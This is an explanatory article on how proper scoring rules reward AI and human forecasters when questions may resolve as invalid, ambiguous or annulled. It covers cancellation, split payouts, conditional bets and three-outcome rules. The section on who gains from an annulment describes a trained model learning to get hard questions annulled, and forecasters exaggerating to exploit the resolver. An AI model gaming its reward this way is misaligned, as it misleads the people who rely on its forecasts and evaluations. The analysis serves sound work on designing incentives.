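# Rewarding AI forecasters when a question may turn out to be invalid

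## Ill-posed questions and how forecasts are scored

A forecasting question asks how likely some future event is, and a forecaster answers with a probability. Once the outcome is known, the organiser scores the forecaster by comparing the probability with the outcome. Forecasting sites and tournaments have scored people this way for years, and AI developers now use the same kind of question to test and train language models.

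The method assumes that every question will eventually have an answer, but some never do. The wording may not fit what happened, the agency that was going to publish the number may shut down, or reports may conflict so that nobody can say what occurred. The organiser then has nothing to score the forecasts against. This is mostly an annoyance with human forecasters, but when an AI system is being trained, the developer has to decide how to handle these questions, and that choice affects what the system learns.

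### What a question contains

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical forecasting question: will representatives of Russia and Ukraine sign a formal ceasefire agreement before March 1, 2026? The full question adds a closing date and resolution criteria, which are the rules for turning events into an answer. It resolves Yes only if authorised representatives of both governments sign a written agreement intended to halt the fighting, and official state sources or major international news outlets confirm the document. An informal understanding or a one-sided pause does not count.

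Metaculus, a platform that scores forecasts from thousands of people, publishes *Question writing and submission guidelines*. Under these guidelines, a question has an open date, a close date after which nobody can change a forecast, and a resolution date by which the outcome should be clear. Question writers should also consider fallback criteria, which are instructions for what to do if the chosen source stops publishing.

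A question's resolution is the official decision on how it came out. The resolver is whoever makes that decision, which may be a staff member, a committee, a group of traders who vote, or an AI system.

### How questions go wrong

An ill-posed question is one whose wording, assumptions or sources do not determine a single answer given what actually happens. A question can have a clear answer in nine out of ten possible futures but not in the tenth, so its writer often cannot see the fault when writing it.

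Underspecified wording is the most familiar fault. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet that by the end of 2021 a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100. It was unclear who had won, because the bet didn't define "restaurant" or say whether "regularly" covered any stretch before the deadline or only the period leading up to it. One candidate was a company's test kitchen, which at first gave its cultured meat away, so even "sell" was in doubt. An arbiter settled the bet but was not certain the decision was right. Wording can also fail because the author forgot a possible result. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question that resolves Yes if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. The wording doesn't settle what happens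 if an article finds that the software wins in a few domains and loses in most of the others.

Other questions rest on an assumption that later proves false. Question writers assume, usually without saying so, that the methodology behind a data series won't change or that an organisation will announce its decision. A question about who wins a televised debate assumes that the debate takes place.

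A question can also become unanswerable when its sources don't provide the necessary data. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes one question that lost its answer because a US government shutdown halted data collection, and two others for which the permitted sources did not publish the required figure. A question may still be resolvable after its source becomes unavailable, since Metaculus administrators will try to find a functional equivalent unless the question's wording rules that out.

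Sometimes the sources exist but disagree. For example, two armies might each report holding the same town on the deadline, with no neutral observer there to check.

A question can fail because the event it asks about has already happened. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would, before 2026, implement a feature to explain its news feed recommendations. The question's author did not know that Facebook already had one. Since the question was about the first occurrence, the administrators resolved it as ambiguous. They would not resolve a question about a nuclear detonation in a Japanese city by 2030 that way, because the common-sense reading is that it refers to the next detonation after 1945.

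Some questions seem ill-posed but still have a clear answer. Bosse and colleagues found that language models working without web research tend to propose "plausible-but-invalid" questions, such as whether a space mission will fly by the end of 2025 when its operators have already moved it to 2026. That question is useless, but its answer is No. Gil describes a more painful case, a betting contract on a North Korean missile launch whose rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The missile flew, the department declined to comment, and the contract resolved No. The question was not ill-posed, because the rules gave one clear answer, but it differed slightly from what people thought they were betting on.

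### Ambiguous and Annulled

Metaculus has two labels for questions it cannot resolve. It labels a question Ambiguous when what happened is unclear, because reports conflict or the information never became available. It labels a question Annulled when what happened is clear but the question is not, for example because its criteria don't cover the outcome. Before April 2023, Ambiguous covered both cases, so some older examples have a label that now looks wrong. Under the current definitions, the Facebook question would be annulled.

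Neither kind gets a score. Metaculus argues that this is fair because two people can read the criteria carefully and reach different, equally reasonable interpretations, and any Yes or No resolution would then penalize one of them for a reasonable reading. The alternative is to let an arbiter rule on the spirit of the question, but Gil points out that forecasters would then have to predict the arbiter's ruling as well as the event, unless the ruling is easy to guess.

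Other platforms use different terms, such as "void" or "N/A". Here, "invalid" covers all of them. Bosse and colleagues use a figure of roughly 8% for the historical share of Metaculus questions that resolved this way.

### Two scores, and why honesty pays

The Brier score comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing for weather forecasters. Let p be the forecast probability of Yes, and let y be 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. The Brier score is (p − y)², a penalty that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for total confidence in the wrong answer. (Some authors add up the squared errors over every possible outcome, as does Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. For a yes-or-no question that exactly doubles the number.)

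The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Its maximum is 0, and it has no lower limit. It can be harsh. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, going from 99% to 99.9% gains about 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the tournament site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

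Why not simply pay people the probability they gave to the right answer? Because that rewards exaggeration. Take a forecaster who believes that Yes has an 80% chance, and work out the average result of reporting different numbers:

| Reported probability of Yes | Naive score (higher is better) | Brier penalty (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.17 | −0.526 |
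| 80% | 0.68 | 0.16 | −0.500 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.17 | −0.545 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −∞ |

Under the naive score the best move is to claim certainty. Under the other two it is to tell the truth, and this holds for any belief. If the forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q. The expected log score, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), has slope q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). This slope is zero only at p = q, where the score is highest.

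A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probabilities gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. Dropping a question from the scoring amounts to giving every forecaster zero on it, whatever they report. That rule is proper, because honest reporting scores no worse than anything else, but it is not strictly proper.

### From score to training reward

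To train a model on a score, a developer sets the sign so that higher is better and has the model answer the same question several times. Turtel and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each against the real outcome, and subtracted the group's average. The training update then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. Suppose the model gives just four answers, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and the event does not happen. The negative Brier scores are −0.0025, −0.01, −0.04 and −0.09, with an average of about −0.036, so the update favours the first two answers over the last two. An answer of 0% would have scored best on this question, so training pushes the model towards honest probabilities only over many questions, some of which resolve Yes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) also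 uses the negative Brier score as its reward, and *AlphaBet* (2026) uses it with an added reward for correct formatting.

All of this arithmetic requires y to be either 1 or 0. Turtel and colleagues exclude any question that cannot resolve unambiguously, so their models train only on questions with a clear answer. Their paper sets a penalty for "invalid outputs", but it applies to replies with no readable probability, not to invalid questions.

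### A question with three endings

Suppose a question asks whether a statistics agency will report unemployment above 6% for November, but a budget fight may close the agency before it publishes the figure. A forecaster estimates a 4% chance that the agency publishes a figure above 6%, a 76% chance that it publishes one at or below 6%, and a 20% chance that it never publishes one and the resolver declares the question invalid.

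A forecast of 4% Yes, 76% No and 20% invalid has an invalidity probability of 20%. Its conditional forecast, the probability of Yes given that the question resolves validly, is 4 / (4 + 76), or 5%.

A form that accepts only one probability can't also record the chance that the question will turn out to be invalid. If a forecaster who sees a 20% chance that no figure will be published enters 5%, the entry looks identical to one from somebody who is sure the question will resolve and gives Yes a 5% chance. A firm whose contract depends on the figure would want to know about the 20% chance, and so would the question's author, who could still name a second source.

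The 5% can also mislead about the chance that unemployment is above 6%. November has an unemployment rate whether or not it is published. The total chance of a rate above 6% is 4% if a shutdown would happen only alongside low unemployment, and 24% if it would happen only alongside high unemployment. The conditional forecast matches the total chance only if high unemployment is exactly as likely with a shutdown as without one. If the wording is at fault, as with the restaurant bet, there may be no hidden fact, and the 20% is the chance that the forecast doesn't describe anything.

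The gap can be much wider than this. Metaculus warns question writers about questions that have no clear way to resolve No, which leaves Yes and Annulled as the only realistic outcomes. If such a question has a 4% chance of resolving Yes and a 96% chance of being annulled, the forecast conditional on it not being annulled is 100%.

Forecasters can estimate the risk that a question will resolve ambiguously, if asked. On Metaculus' *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?*, 760 people made forecasts, the community prediction stood at 25%, and the question resolved Ambiguous. A companion question asked whether the Kyiv question would resolve ambiguously. Its 28 forecasters put the chance at 50%, and it resolved Yes. A single 50% forecast is little evidence that forecasters can predict ambiguity well, but the companion question gave readers an estimate of that risk,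 which they couldn't have inferred from the 25% prediction alone.

### Hard questions are not invalid questions

A question's difficulty depends on how much a forecaster can know beforehand. This is separate from its validity, which depends on whether there will be an answer afterwards. For example, nobody can do better than a one-in-six forecast that a fair die will land on six, but the question is valid because the result will be clear once the die stops.

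Metaculus recommends checking whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively if a question's criteria came true, a test it credits to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because seeing the whole future would not settle what "decline" means. "Will the US lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050?" passes, though it is still very hard to answer. Bosse and colleagues divide difficulty into research difficulty (getting better information) and judgment difficulty (making better use of the same information). More effort or skill helps with both, but cannot settle what "decline" means.

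The clairvoyant is less help with the unemployment question, which is clearly worded but could still turn out to be invalid, depending on what happens. In most futures the clairvoyant can read off a figure, but in some there is no office left to publish one. Calling the question "valid" or "invalid" in advance would sometimes be wrong, so the forecaster needs to estimate the probability that it will be invalid.

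The chances of Yes, No and Invalid are 50/50/0 for a coin toss and 4/76/20 for the unemployment question. The coin toss is certain to be valid, but its outcome is as uncertain as a yes-or-no outcome can be. On unemployment, the forecaster is fairly confident about the figure but unsure whether there will be one. If a model declines to answer both questions, its user cannot tell which is hard to predict and which may never resolve.

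## What forecasters gain by reporting when invalid questions are cancelled, split or forced

Suppose the form for the unemployment question has room for only one number, the probability of Yes. The best report for a forecaster who believes 4% Yes, 76% No and 20% Invalid then depends on what the organiser will do if the agency never publishes a figure, even though the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. The best report is 5% if the organiser cancels the question, 14% if the organiser scores it as half Yes and half No, and 4% if the organiser counts it as No.

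### The best report under each rule

Let a, b and v be the forecaster's probabilities of Yes, No and Invalid, and let p be the number on the form. Under a cancellation rule the invalid futures add nothing to the Brier penalty, so the expected penalty is

a(1 − p)² + bp² = (a + b)[(p − c)² + c(1 − c)], where c = a/(a + b).

As with the ordinary Brier score, honesty about c gives the lowest penalty, so the best report is the conditional forecast, 5%.

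Under a fixed-payout rule the organiser scores an invalid question as if its outcome were some share s between 0 and 1. The expected penalty becomes a(1 − p)² + bp² + v(s − p)², which is lowest at

p = a + vs.

With a 50/50 payout, s is one half and the best report is 4% + 10% = 14%. The same formula applies to forced resolution. Counting invalid questions as No sets s to zero and makes the best report 4%, while counting them as Yes sets s to one and makes it 24%. If the resolver will pick a side but nobody knows which, s is the forecaster's probability that the resolver will pick Yes. The best reports are the same under the log score in all these cases.

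| Reported probability of Yes | Expected Brier penalty if invalid questions are cancelled | If they pay 50/50 | If they count as No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.0381 | 0.0804 | 0.0384 |
| 5% | 0.0380 | 0.0785 | 0.0385 |
| 14% | 0.0445 | 0.0704 | 0.0484 |

A forecaster who confuses cancellation with a forced No loses only about 0.0001 here, a negligible amount, but only because the risk of invalidity is modest. If the forecaster instead believes the chances are 4% Yes, 16% No and 80% Invalid, the best probability to report for Yes is 20% when invalid questions are cancelled, 44% when they are split 50/50, and 4% when they are forced to No.

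The 14% is not the chance that the question resolves Yes, the chance of Yes given a valid resolution, or the chance that unemployment is above 6%. Readers can't work out a forecaster's beliefs from it either, since somebody with beliefs of 14/86/0 and somebody with beliefs of 0/72/28 would both report 14%. In a betting market with this payout, a Yes share that pays $1 is worth 14 cents, so a trader who spots the risk of a shutdown while others still price the share at 5 cents can buy it for less than it is worth.

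The same arithmetic applies in training. Suppose the question on which the model answered 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% turns out to be invalid. If the developer cancels it, every answer gets zero, which is also the group average, so the question has no effect on the model. If the developer resolves it 50/50, the update favours 20% and 30% because they are closer to 50%. If the developer resolves it as No, the update favours 5% and 10%.

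### Partial answers

A resolver can set the share after seeing the evidence. For the earlier question about whether speech recognition software makes fewer errors than people, a journal article might find that it does in three domains out of ten. The resolver could then resolve the question at 30% instead of annulling it.

Both standard scores can handle a question that is split 30% Yes and 70% No. The log score becomes 0.3 ln p + 0.7 ln(1 − p), a weighted average of the Yes and No scores. For the Brier score, the organiser can either average the two penalties with the same weights or use (p − 0.3)². These two versions differ by 0.3 × 0.7 whatever the forecaster reports, so the same report is best under both.

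The forecaster's best report is the expected value of the resolution. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) defines a proper scoring rule for any numerical quantity, with Yes-or-No events as a special case, as one under which reporting the expected value minimises the forecaster's expected penalty. For example, a forecaster who thinks a question is equally likely to resolve at 30% or 100% should report 65%.

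The 30% depends on the resolver's decision to count domains and to count them equally. Another resolver might decide that software has to win in every domain, and resolve the question No. A forecaster who is sure about the three domains, but sees a one-in-three chance of that stricter reading, should report 20%. The scoring rule is still proper, but for a forecast of the resolver's ruling. Gil's objection to arbiters applies here too, and publishing the counting method beforehand removes most of it. Publishing the method won't help with problems that the question's author did not foresee, and such problems make many questions invalid.

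### Called-off bets

Cancelling a bet when its condition fails is a standard way to define conditional probability. The idea comes from Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who based probability on the bets a person would accept. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, traces it to a typescript from September 1928. There de Finetti considers a bet that "if I throw a coin, it will show head". If nobody throws the coin, the bettor can't claim to have won, even though formal logic treats an "if" statement with a false condition as true. In lectures at Trieste in 1932, he used a football bet that is void if the match ends in a draw. He gave statements whose condition fails a third value besides true and false, which he first called "insignificant" and later "indeterminate".

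By 1937 de Finetti had shown what such a bet must cost. His argument also applies to the unemployment question. Suppose someone thinks 4 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the agency publishes a figure above 6%, and 20 cents is fair for a ticket that pays $1 if it publishes no figure. Suppose they also think 10 cents is fair for a called-off ticket, which pays $1 for a figure above 6%, pays nothing for a lower figure, and refunds its price if the agency publishes no figure.

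The above-6% ticket, at 4 cents, and a tenth of a no-figure ticket, at 2 cents, together cost 6 cents and pay exactly what the called-off ticket pays in all three futures. A person with these prices would buy the called-off ticket for 10 cents and sell the bundle for 6, losing 4 cents whatever happens. The only price for the called-off ticket that avoids a sure loss is 5 cents, the conditional forecast.

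De Finetti also used penalties instead of bets. Schervish and colleagues write the penalty as H(X − q)², where X is the outcome, q is the forecast, and H is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. This is the Brier score with a cancellation rule. De Finetti proved that a forecaster must give the same number in both versions to avoid sure losses in the bets and needless penalties in the scoring. According to *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023), any bounded, continuous and strictly proper score can replace the squared error without changing which sets of forecasts avoid needless penalties.

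Cancellation is therefore a good rule for someone who wants a conditional forecast, and Metaculus deliberately uses it this way. Its conditional pairs link a parent question to a child question. Forecasters give two probabilities for the child, one if the parent resolves Yes and one if it resolves No. In Metaculus's example, the parent is about rain today and the child is about rain tomorrow. It rains today, so Metaculus annuls the "if No" forecast and doesn't score it. The next day is dry, so the "if Yes" forecast resolves No and is scored normally.

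In a conditional pair, unlike an ordinary annulled question, forecasters can see the condition, so nobody mistakes the forecast for an unconditional one. Forecasters also have a reason to estimate how likely the condition is, because the parent question, on whether the condition is met, is itself scored.

### The risk that goes unscored

Nobody has that reason on an ordinary question with a cancellation rule. Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, studied a closely related problem, where users care only about part of the range of outcomes, such as heavy financial losses. One of their scoring rules rescales the forecast so that its probabilities inside that region add up to one, then gives a score only if the outcome falls there. They prove that this rule is proper and note that its logarithmic form is "insensitive" to the probability of the region itself.

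If the region is the set of valid outcomes, this describes a cancellation rule. A forecaster with beliefs of 4/76/20 and another with beliefs of 2/38/60 both enter 5%, and they get the same score whatever happens. The second forecaster thinks the question is three times as likely to turn out invalid, and may have spent a day reading about the budget talks to reach that view, but the score doesn't reward it. Holzmann and Klar fix this by adding a second score for the probability of the region, which requires a form where forecasters can enter that probability.

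The other two rules give forecasters some reward for knowing about the shutdown, but they make that knowledge hard to recover. Under a 50/50 payout, a forecaster who ignores the risk and enters 5% has an expected penalty 0.008 higher than one who enters 14%. Under a forced No, forecasters score better if they know that a shutdown makes Yes less likely, but they gain nothing by distinguishing a shutdown from a published figure of 5%.

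Cancellation also reduces the reward for research. Suppose a day's work would move a forecaster from 15% to a correct conditional forecast of 5%. That lowers the expected Brier penalty by 0.01 if the question is sure to be valid, by 0.008 if it has a 20% chance of being cancelled, and by 0.002 if it has an 80% chance. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a post from the prediction market site Manifold, warns that traders who think N/A is at all likely have less reason to work on getting the price right. In the extreme case, where the condition has zero probability, Schervish and colleagues note that de Finetti's tests put no restriction on the forecast.

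### Questions that can only end in Yes

One example is a question about whether a minister knew of a leak before the newspapers printed it, with documents as the only permitted evidence. A document might show that the minister knew, but it is hard to imagine one showing that the minister did not. Metaculus warns about questions like this, which have no clear way to resolve No. Here b is close to zero, so the best report is close to 100%, whether the chance of finding a document that shows the minister knew is 40% or 0.4%.

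The algebra is correct, and so is the forecast of 99%, because the answer will be Yes if the question counts at all. But a reader who sees 99% next to a question about a minister's honesty will not realize that the figure assumes the question counts.

Metaculus adds that such questions create bad incentives if the administrators decide not to annul. Suppose there is a 4% chance of Yes. If the resolver would annul in all other cases, the best report is 100%. It drops to 29% if the resolver would rule No in one out of ten of those cases, and to 8% if the resolver would rule No in half of them. The forecast then depends more on the resolver's habits than on the minister, and a wrong guess about those habits can lose a forecaster many points. Metaculus' Baseline score is a log score rescaled so that a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. On this scale, a forecaster who enters 99.9%,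 the highest forecast Metaculus accepts, gets −897 if the question resolves No.

A general formula covers all of these cases. Let q be the probability that the event happens, let w₁ be the chance that the question gets scored if it does, and let w₀ be the chance that it gets scored if it doesn't. The best report is

w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

This is the Yes-or-No version of a result in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015), which uses it to explain what goes wrong when people judge forecasts only after a disaster. If w₁ and w₀ are equal, they drop out and the best report is q, however many questions the organiser cancels. Cancellations distort a forecast of the event only if they are more common with one answer than with the other.

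Lerch and colleagues agree with Holzmann and Klar on the mathematics, but the former call this kind of scoring improper and the latter call theirs proper because the labels depend on what the organiser says the number means. In the minister question, 100% is the honest answer if the organiser asks for the probability of Yes given that the question gets scored, but an exaggeration that improves the forecaster's score if the organiser asks whether the minister knew.

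The exaggeration can be enough to rank the worst forecaster first. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn around a mean that varied by case. An honest forecaster always predicted the mean, while an "extremist" knew the mean but always added 2.5. Over all the cases, the extremist had a mean squared error of 6.96, against 0.67 for the honest forecaster. But when they counted only the cases above the top 5% threshold, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The reversal did not happen when outcomes were highly predictable, because the honest forecaster then anticipated the extreme cases. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes why forecasters are tempted to predict disaster. If it doesn't come, nobody checks the forecast, and if it does, the forecaster looks brilliant.

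The same problem can arise within a single valid question. A question such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve Yes early but can resolve No only at the end. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole life of the question and counts the days left after an early Yes as zeros, so every day has a weight fixed in advance. If Metaculus dropped those days instead, and a landing would come a tenth of the way through the period, each day before the landing would count ten times as much as the same day on a question that ran to the end. By the formula above, somebody who believed in a 10% chance of a landing should then start by forecasting about 53%.

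### Missing answers

The formula requires w₁ and w₀, which are difficult to know because nobody sees the outcomes of cancelled questions. Medical statisticians have the same problem when patients leave a study before the event of interest has happened to them. The researchers know only that a patient was still well at the last visit.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, deal with this by cutting off the forecast in the same way as the data and scoring what is left. A forecast for a patient who left after two years is scored only on the probability it gave to the event happening later than two years. When departure times are random, their method recovers the true distribution of event times only if, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, leaving the study is unrelated to when the event will come. Even then,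 it recovers only the part of the distribution that the study follows patients long enough to observe.

The assumption is sometimes reasonable for forecasting questions. Suppose half of all months are calm, and the agency always publishes the unemployment rate. The other half are tense, and a budget fight leads to a shutdown that prevents publication half the time. A model has an average Brier penalty of 0.02 in calm months and 0.10 in tense ones. Its average is 0.06 over all months but only 0.047 over published months, because half of the tense months are missing. If, within each kind of month, a shutdown is unrelated to the unemployment rate, the evaluator can correct for this by counting every published tense month twice. A weighted Brier score from 1999 uses this principle, and Jonkers and colleagues obtain it as a special case of their method. Dropping annulled questions from a test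 set without reporting them leaves the average uncorrected, which can make a model that is weak on fragile questions look better than it is.

The correction fails if the agency closes because the figure is bad, since the published months then don't show how bad the unpublished ones were. Forecasters need an outside assumption to narrow the range of 4% to 24% for the probability that unemployment is above 6%. A forecaster who thinks that 30% of shutdowns would hide a rate above 6% gets 4% + 0.3 × 20% = 10%. An organiser could score that forecast only by finding another measure of unemployment, perhaps from payroll tax records.

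An invalid question differs from an abstention in a way that matters for evaluation. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat a model's refusals as missing data and ask how the model would have scored if it had been forced to answer. Its score on the questions it did answer is usually a poor guide, since models tend to refuse where they are weak. The correct answer must therefore not influence the decision to refuse, except through what the model sees in the question. Choe and colleagues show that this condition holds if the test data are separate from the training data, because the model then decides whether to refuse without seeing the answer. They also need every kind of question to have some chance of being answered, because if the model always refuses one kind, there are no scores from which to estimate its performance on that kind.

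That guarantee fails when an agency suppresses a bad figure, because the agency has seen the answer. If the wording is at fault, as in the cultured meat bet, the question may have no answer.

### Who gains from an annulment

All of these derivations assume that the forecaster can't affect whether the question is annulled, but sometimes they can. People complain to administrators that the criteria are unclear, and a language model has more direct influence if it also writes or resolves the questions.

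It then matters what score counts as zero. Adding a constant to the score of every valid question leaves the best report unchanged, as long as the forecaster has no influence over validity. But an annulled question scores zero, so the constant determines whether zero is a good result or a bad one. These are the expected scores of an honest forecaster who knows that the question will be valid unless someone intervenes:

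| Score (higher is better) | Question with a 5% chance of Yes | Coin toss | Annulled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.199 | −0.693 | 0 |
| Negative Brier score | −0.048 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 minus the Brier score | +0.203 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 minus the Brier score | +0.953 | +0.75 | 0 |

Under the log score or the negative Brier score, an annulled question earns the same score as a perfect forecast. A forecaster who wants the highest score should therefore get questions annulled whenever possible, and should try hardest on a coin toss, where an honest forecast has the lowest expected score. A model trained on either score, with some influence over annulment, would learn to get difficult questions annulled, whether or not they were valid.

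With 0.25 added, annulment never helps an honest forecaster on average. Metaculus' Baseline score is also zero at a forecast of 50%. As of November 2023, the average Baseline score on Yes-or-No questions was +13, so an annulment usually lost people points. Metaculus' Peer score compares each forecaster with the others, and the scores on each question add up to zero, so an annulment hurts those who forecast better than the rest and helps those who did worse.

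These are averages from before the outcome is known, and the incentives are different afterwards. In an example from Metaculus, someone who enters 80% gets +68 if the answer is Yes and −132 if it is No. Once a No looks certain, getting the question annulled saves that person 132 points. In a more extreme example from the Manifold post, a trader creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and puts everything on Yes. If aliens come, the trader wins a fortune. If they don't, the trader raises concerns about fairness in the hope that the market resolves N/A.

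A forecaster who expects to have this influence also gains by exaggerating from the start. If the forecaster can get nine out of ten No resolutions annulled, w₀ falls to 0.1 and the best report for an event with a 5% chance rises to 34%. If the forecaster can get every No resolution annulled, the best report rises to 100%, because an ordinary question can then only resolve Yes or be annulled. Metaculus partly defends against this by demanding stronger evidence for complaints about wording that nobody raised while the question was open.

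Using 1 minus the Brier score would go further. It never falls below zero, so even a forecaster who was completely wrong has nothing to gain from an annulment. But it rewards people just for taking part. Metaculus' old points system, which it replaced in late 2023, offered guaranteed gains on many questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports the complaint that someone who entered random numbers on a thousand questions would beat someone who spent an hour on one. Forecasters scored this way also have a reason to push for a question to be resolved, whatever the answer, when the organiser ought to annul it.

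None of this arithmetic holds if forecasters care only about coming first. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give the example of two forecasters who compete for one prize and believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the one who believes 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they instead report anything above 90%, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. In such a contest, a forecaster who is ahead near the end would be glad to have the remaining questions annulled, whichever score in the table is used.

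## Scoring rules that include an invalid outcome

An organiser who wants to reward forecasters for reading about the budget talks must give them somewhere to enter what they learned. The form could have a third box for Invalid, ask for the invalidity probability and the conditional forecast as two separate numbers, or have a button that declares the question invalid. A forecaster who believes 4% Yes, 76% No and 20% Invalid would report the 20% in a box, but would usually not press the button.

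### A third box

Under a three-outcome rule, the forecaster spreads probability over Yes, No and Invalid, and the organiser scores the forecast against the actual outcome. The log score is still the logarithm of the probability given to that outcome. The Brier penalty adds up the squared errors over all three outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. If the question is invalid, a forecast of 4% Yes, 76% No and 20% Invalid has a penalty of 0.04² + 0.76² + 0.80², or 1.219.

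| What happens | Log score (higher is better) | Part for validity | Part for the answer | Brier penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −3.219 | −0.223 | −2.996 | 1.539 |
| No | −0.274 | −0.223 | −0.051 | 0.099 |
| Invalid | −1.609 | −1.609 | none | 1.219 |

Both versions are strictly proper, as Neyman explains, for the same reason as with two outcomes.

The forecasters with beliefs of 4/76/20 and 2/38/60 always get the same score under a cancellation rule, but they get different scores when the rule includes an invalid outcome. If the agency closes, the log score is −1.609 for the first belief and −0.511 for the second. If the agency publishes a low figure, the scores are −0.274 and −0.968. A betting market can create a similar incentive by selling Invalid shares alongside Yes and No shares.

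### Why the log score splits and the Brier score doesn't

The two middle columns of the table come from a simple identity. With a for the probability of Yes and v for the invalidity probability,

ln a = ln(1 − v) + ln(a / (1 − v)).

The term ln(1 − v) is the log score for predicting that the question would be valid. The other term is the log score of the conditional forecast, here 5%. The score splits the same way if the answer is No. If the question is invalid, the score is ln v, and the conditional forecast doesn't affect it. So the three-outcome log rule equals the cancellation rule plus a separate score for predicting validity.

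The Brier score mixes the forecast of invalidity with the forecast of unemployment. Suppose a second forecaster also sees a 20% risk of invalidity but has no idea about unemployment, and enters 40/40/20. If the agency never publishes, both forecasters get −1.609 under the log score. Under the Brier score, the second forecaster's penalty is 0.96 and the first forecaster's is 1.219, although they agreed about the shutdown and nobody learned the unemployment rate. The Brier version is still proper, because these differences balance out on average for an honest forecaster, but they make individual scores hard to interpret. It also reduces the reward for research. Compared with a cancellation rule, the three-outcome Brier score multiplies the expected gain from a better conditional forecast by 1 − v. The forecaster gets four fifths as much for studying unemployment when the risk is 20%, and one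 fifth as much when it is 80%.

The Brier version has a further problem when a model always enters 0% for Invalid, perhaps because it has seen few invalid questions. The model's best report is then 14% Yes and 86% No, the same as under a 50/50 payout, because its penalty on an invalid question is smallest when Yes and No are equal. Under the log version, a model that always enters the same small probability for Invalid should still divide the rest between Yes and No in the ratio 5 to 95.

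These differences appear only with a third outcome. On a yes-or-no form, a forecaster who enters 5% for Yes must give No 95%, so any score can be written in terms of the probability given to what happened. With three outcomes, the forecaster must also choose how to split the remaining 95%. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) shows that the log score is then the only proper score that depends only on the probability given to what happened, apart from rescaling it or adding a constant. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) also singles out the log score, by requiring that scores stay consistent when two of the three outcomes are grouped, as Yes and No are here.

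Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proved a version of this for markets. With three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic rule always leaves the probability of a condition unchanged when a trader bets on what happens if the condition holds. In a market scoring rule, anyone can replace the current forecast, and they receive the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. Suppose the market gives 4% to Yes, 76% to No and 20% to invalid, and a trader bets on Yes against No, with nothing at stake if the question is invalid. If the trader raises the probability of Yes, given that the question is valid, from 5% to 50%, then under the Brier score the market's probability of invalidity also falls from 20% to about 10%. Anyone watching would think that somebody had good news about the budget talks.

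Under the log score, a model that gives Invalid a probability of zero scores minus infinity if the organiser annuls the question. Anyone who trains on this score therefore needs to set a minimum probability for each outcome.

### Two scores added together

The organiser can also ask for the two numbers directly. Let u be the reported invalidity probability and p the reported conditional forecast. Let z be 1 if the question turns out invalid and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be the answer. With Brier penalties the two-part rule is

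α(u − z)² + β(1 − z)(p − y)²,

where α and β are positive weights that the organiser chooses in advance. If the forecaster's true beliefs are v for invalidity and m for the conditional forecast, dishonest reports raise the expected penalty by

α(u − v)² + β(1 − v)(p − m)².

Neither term can be negative, and both are zero only for honest reports, whatever the weights. (If v is 100%, the conditional forecast never gets a score, so p can be anything.) Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, give the general result that a sum of proper scores for parts of a forecast is proper, and is strictly proper if each score is strictly proper and the parts together determine the whole forecast. In this example, 20% and 5% determine the whole forecast of 4/76/20. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) covers the same construction, including conditional parts.

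The two parts of the rule can use different scores. An organiser could use the log score for invalidity, where small probabilities matter, and the Brier score for the answer. If both parts use the log score and have equal weight, the two-part rule is the same as the three-outcome log rule. Metaculus came close to a two-part rule with its question about Russian troops entering Kyiv, because it also scored people on a companion question about whether the first would resolve ambiguously.

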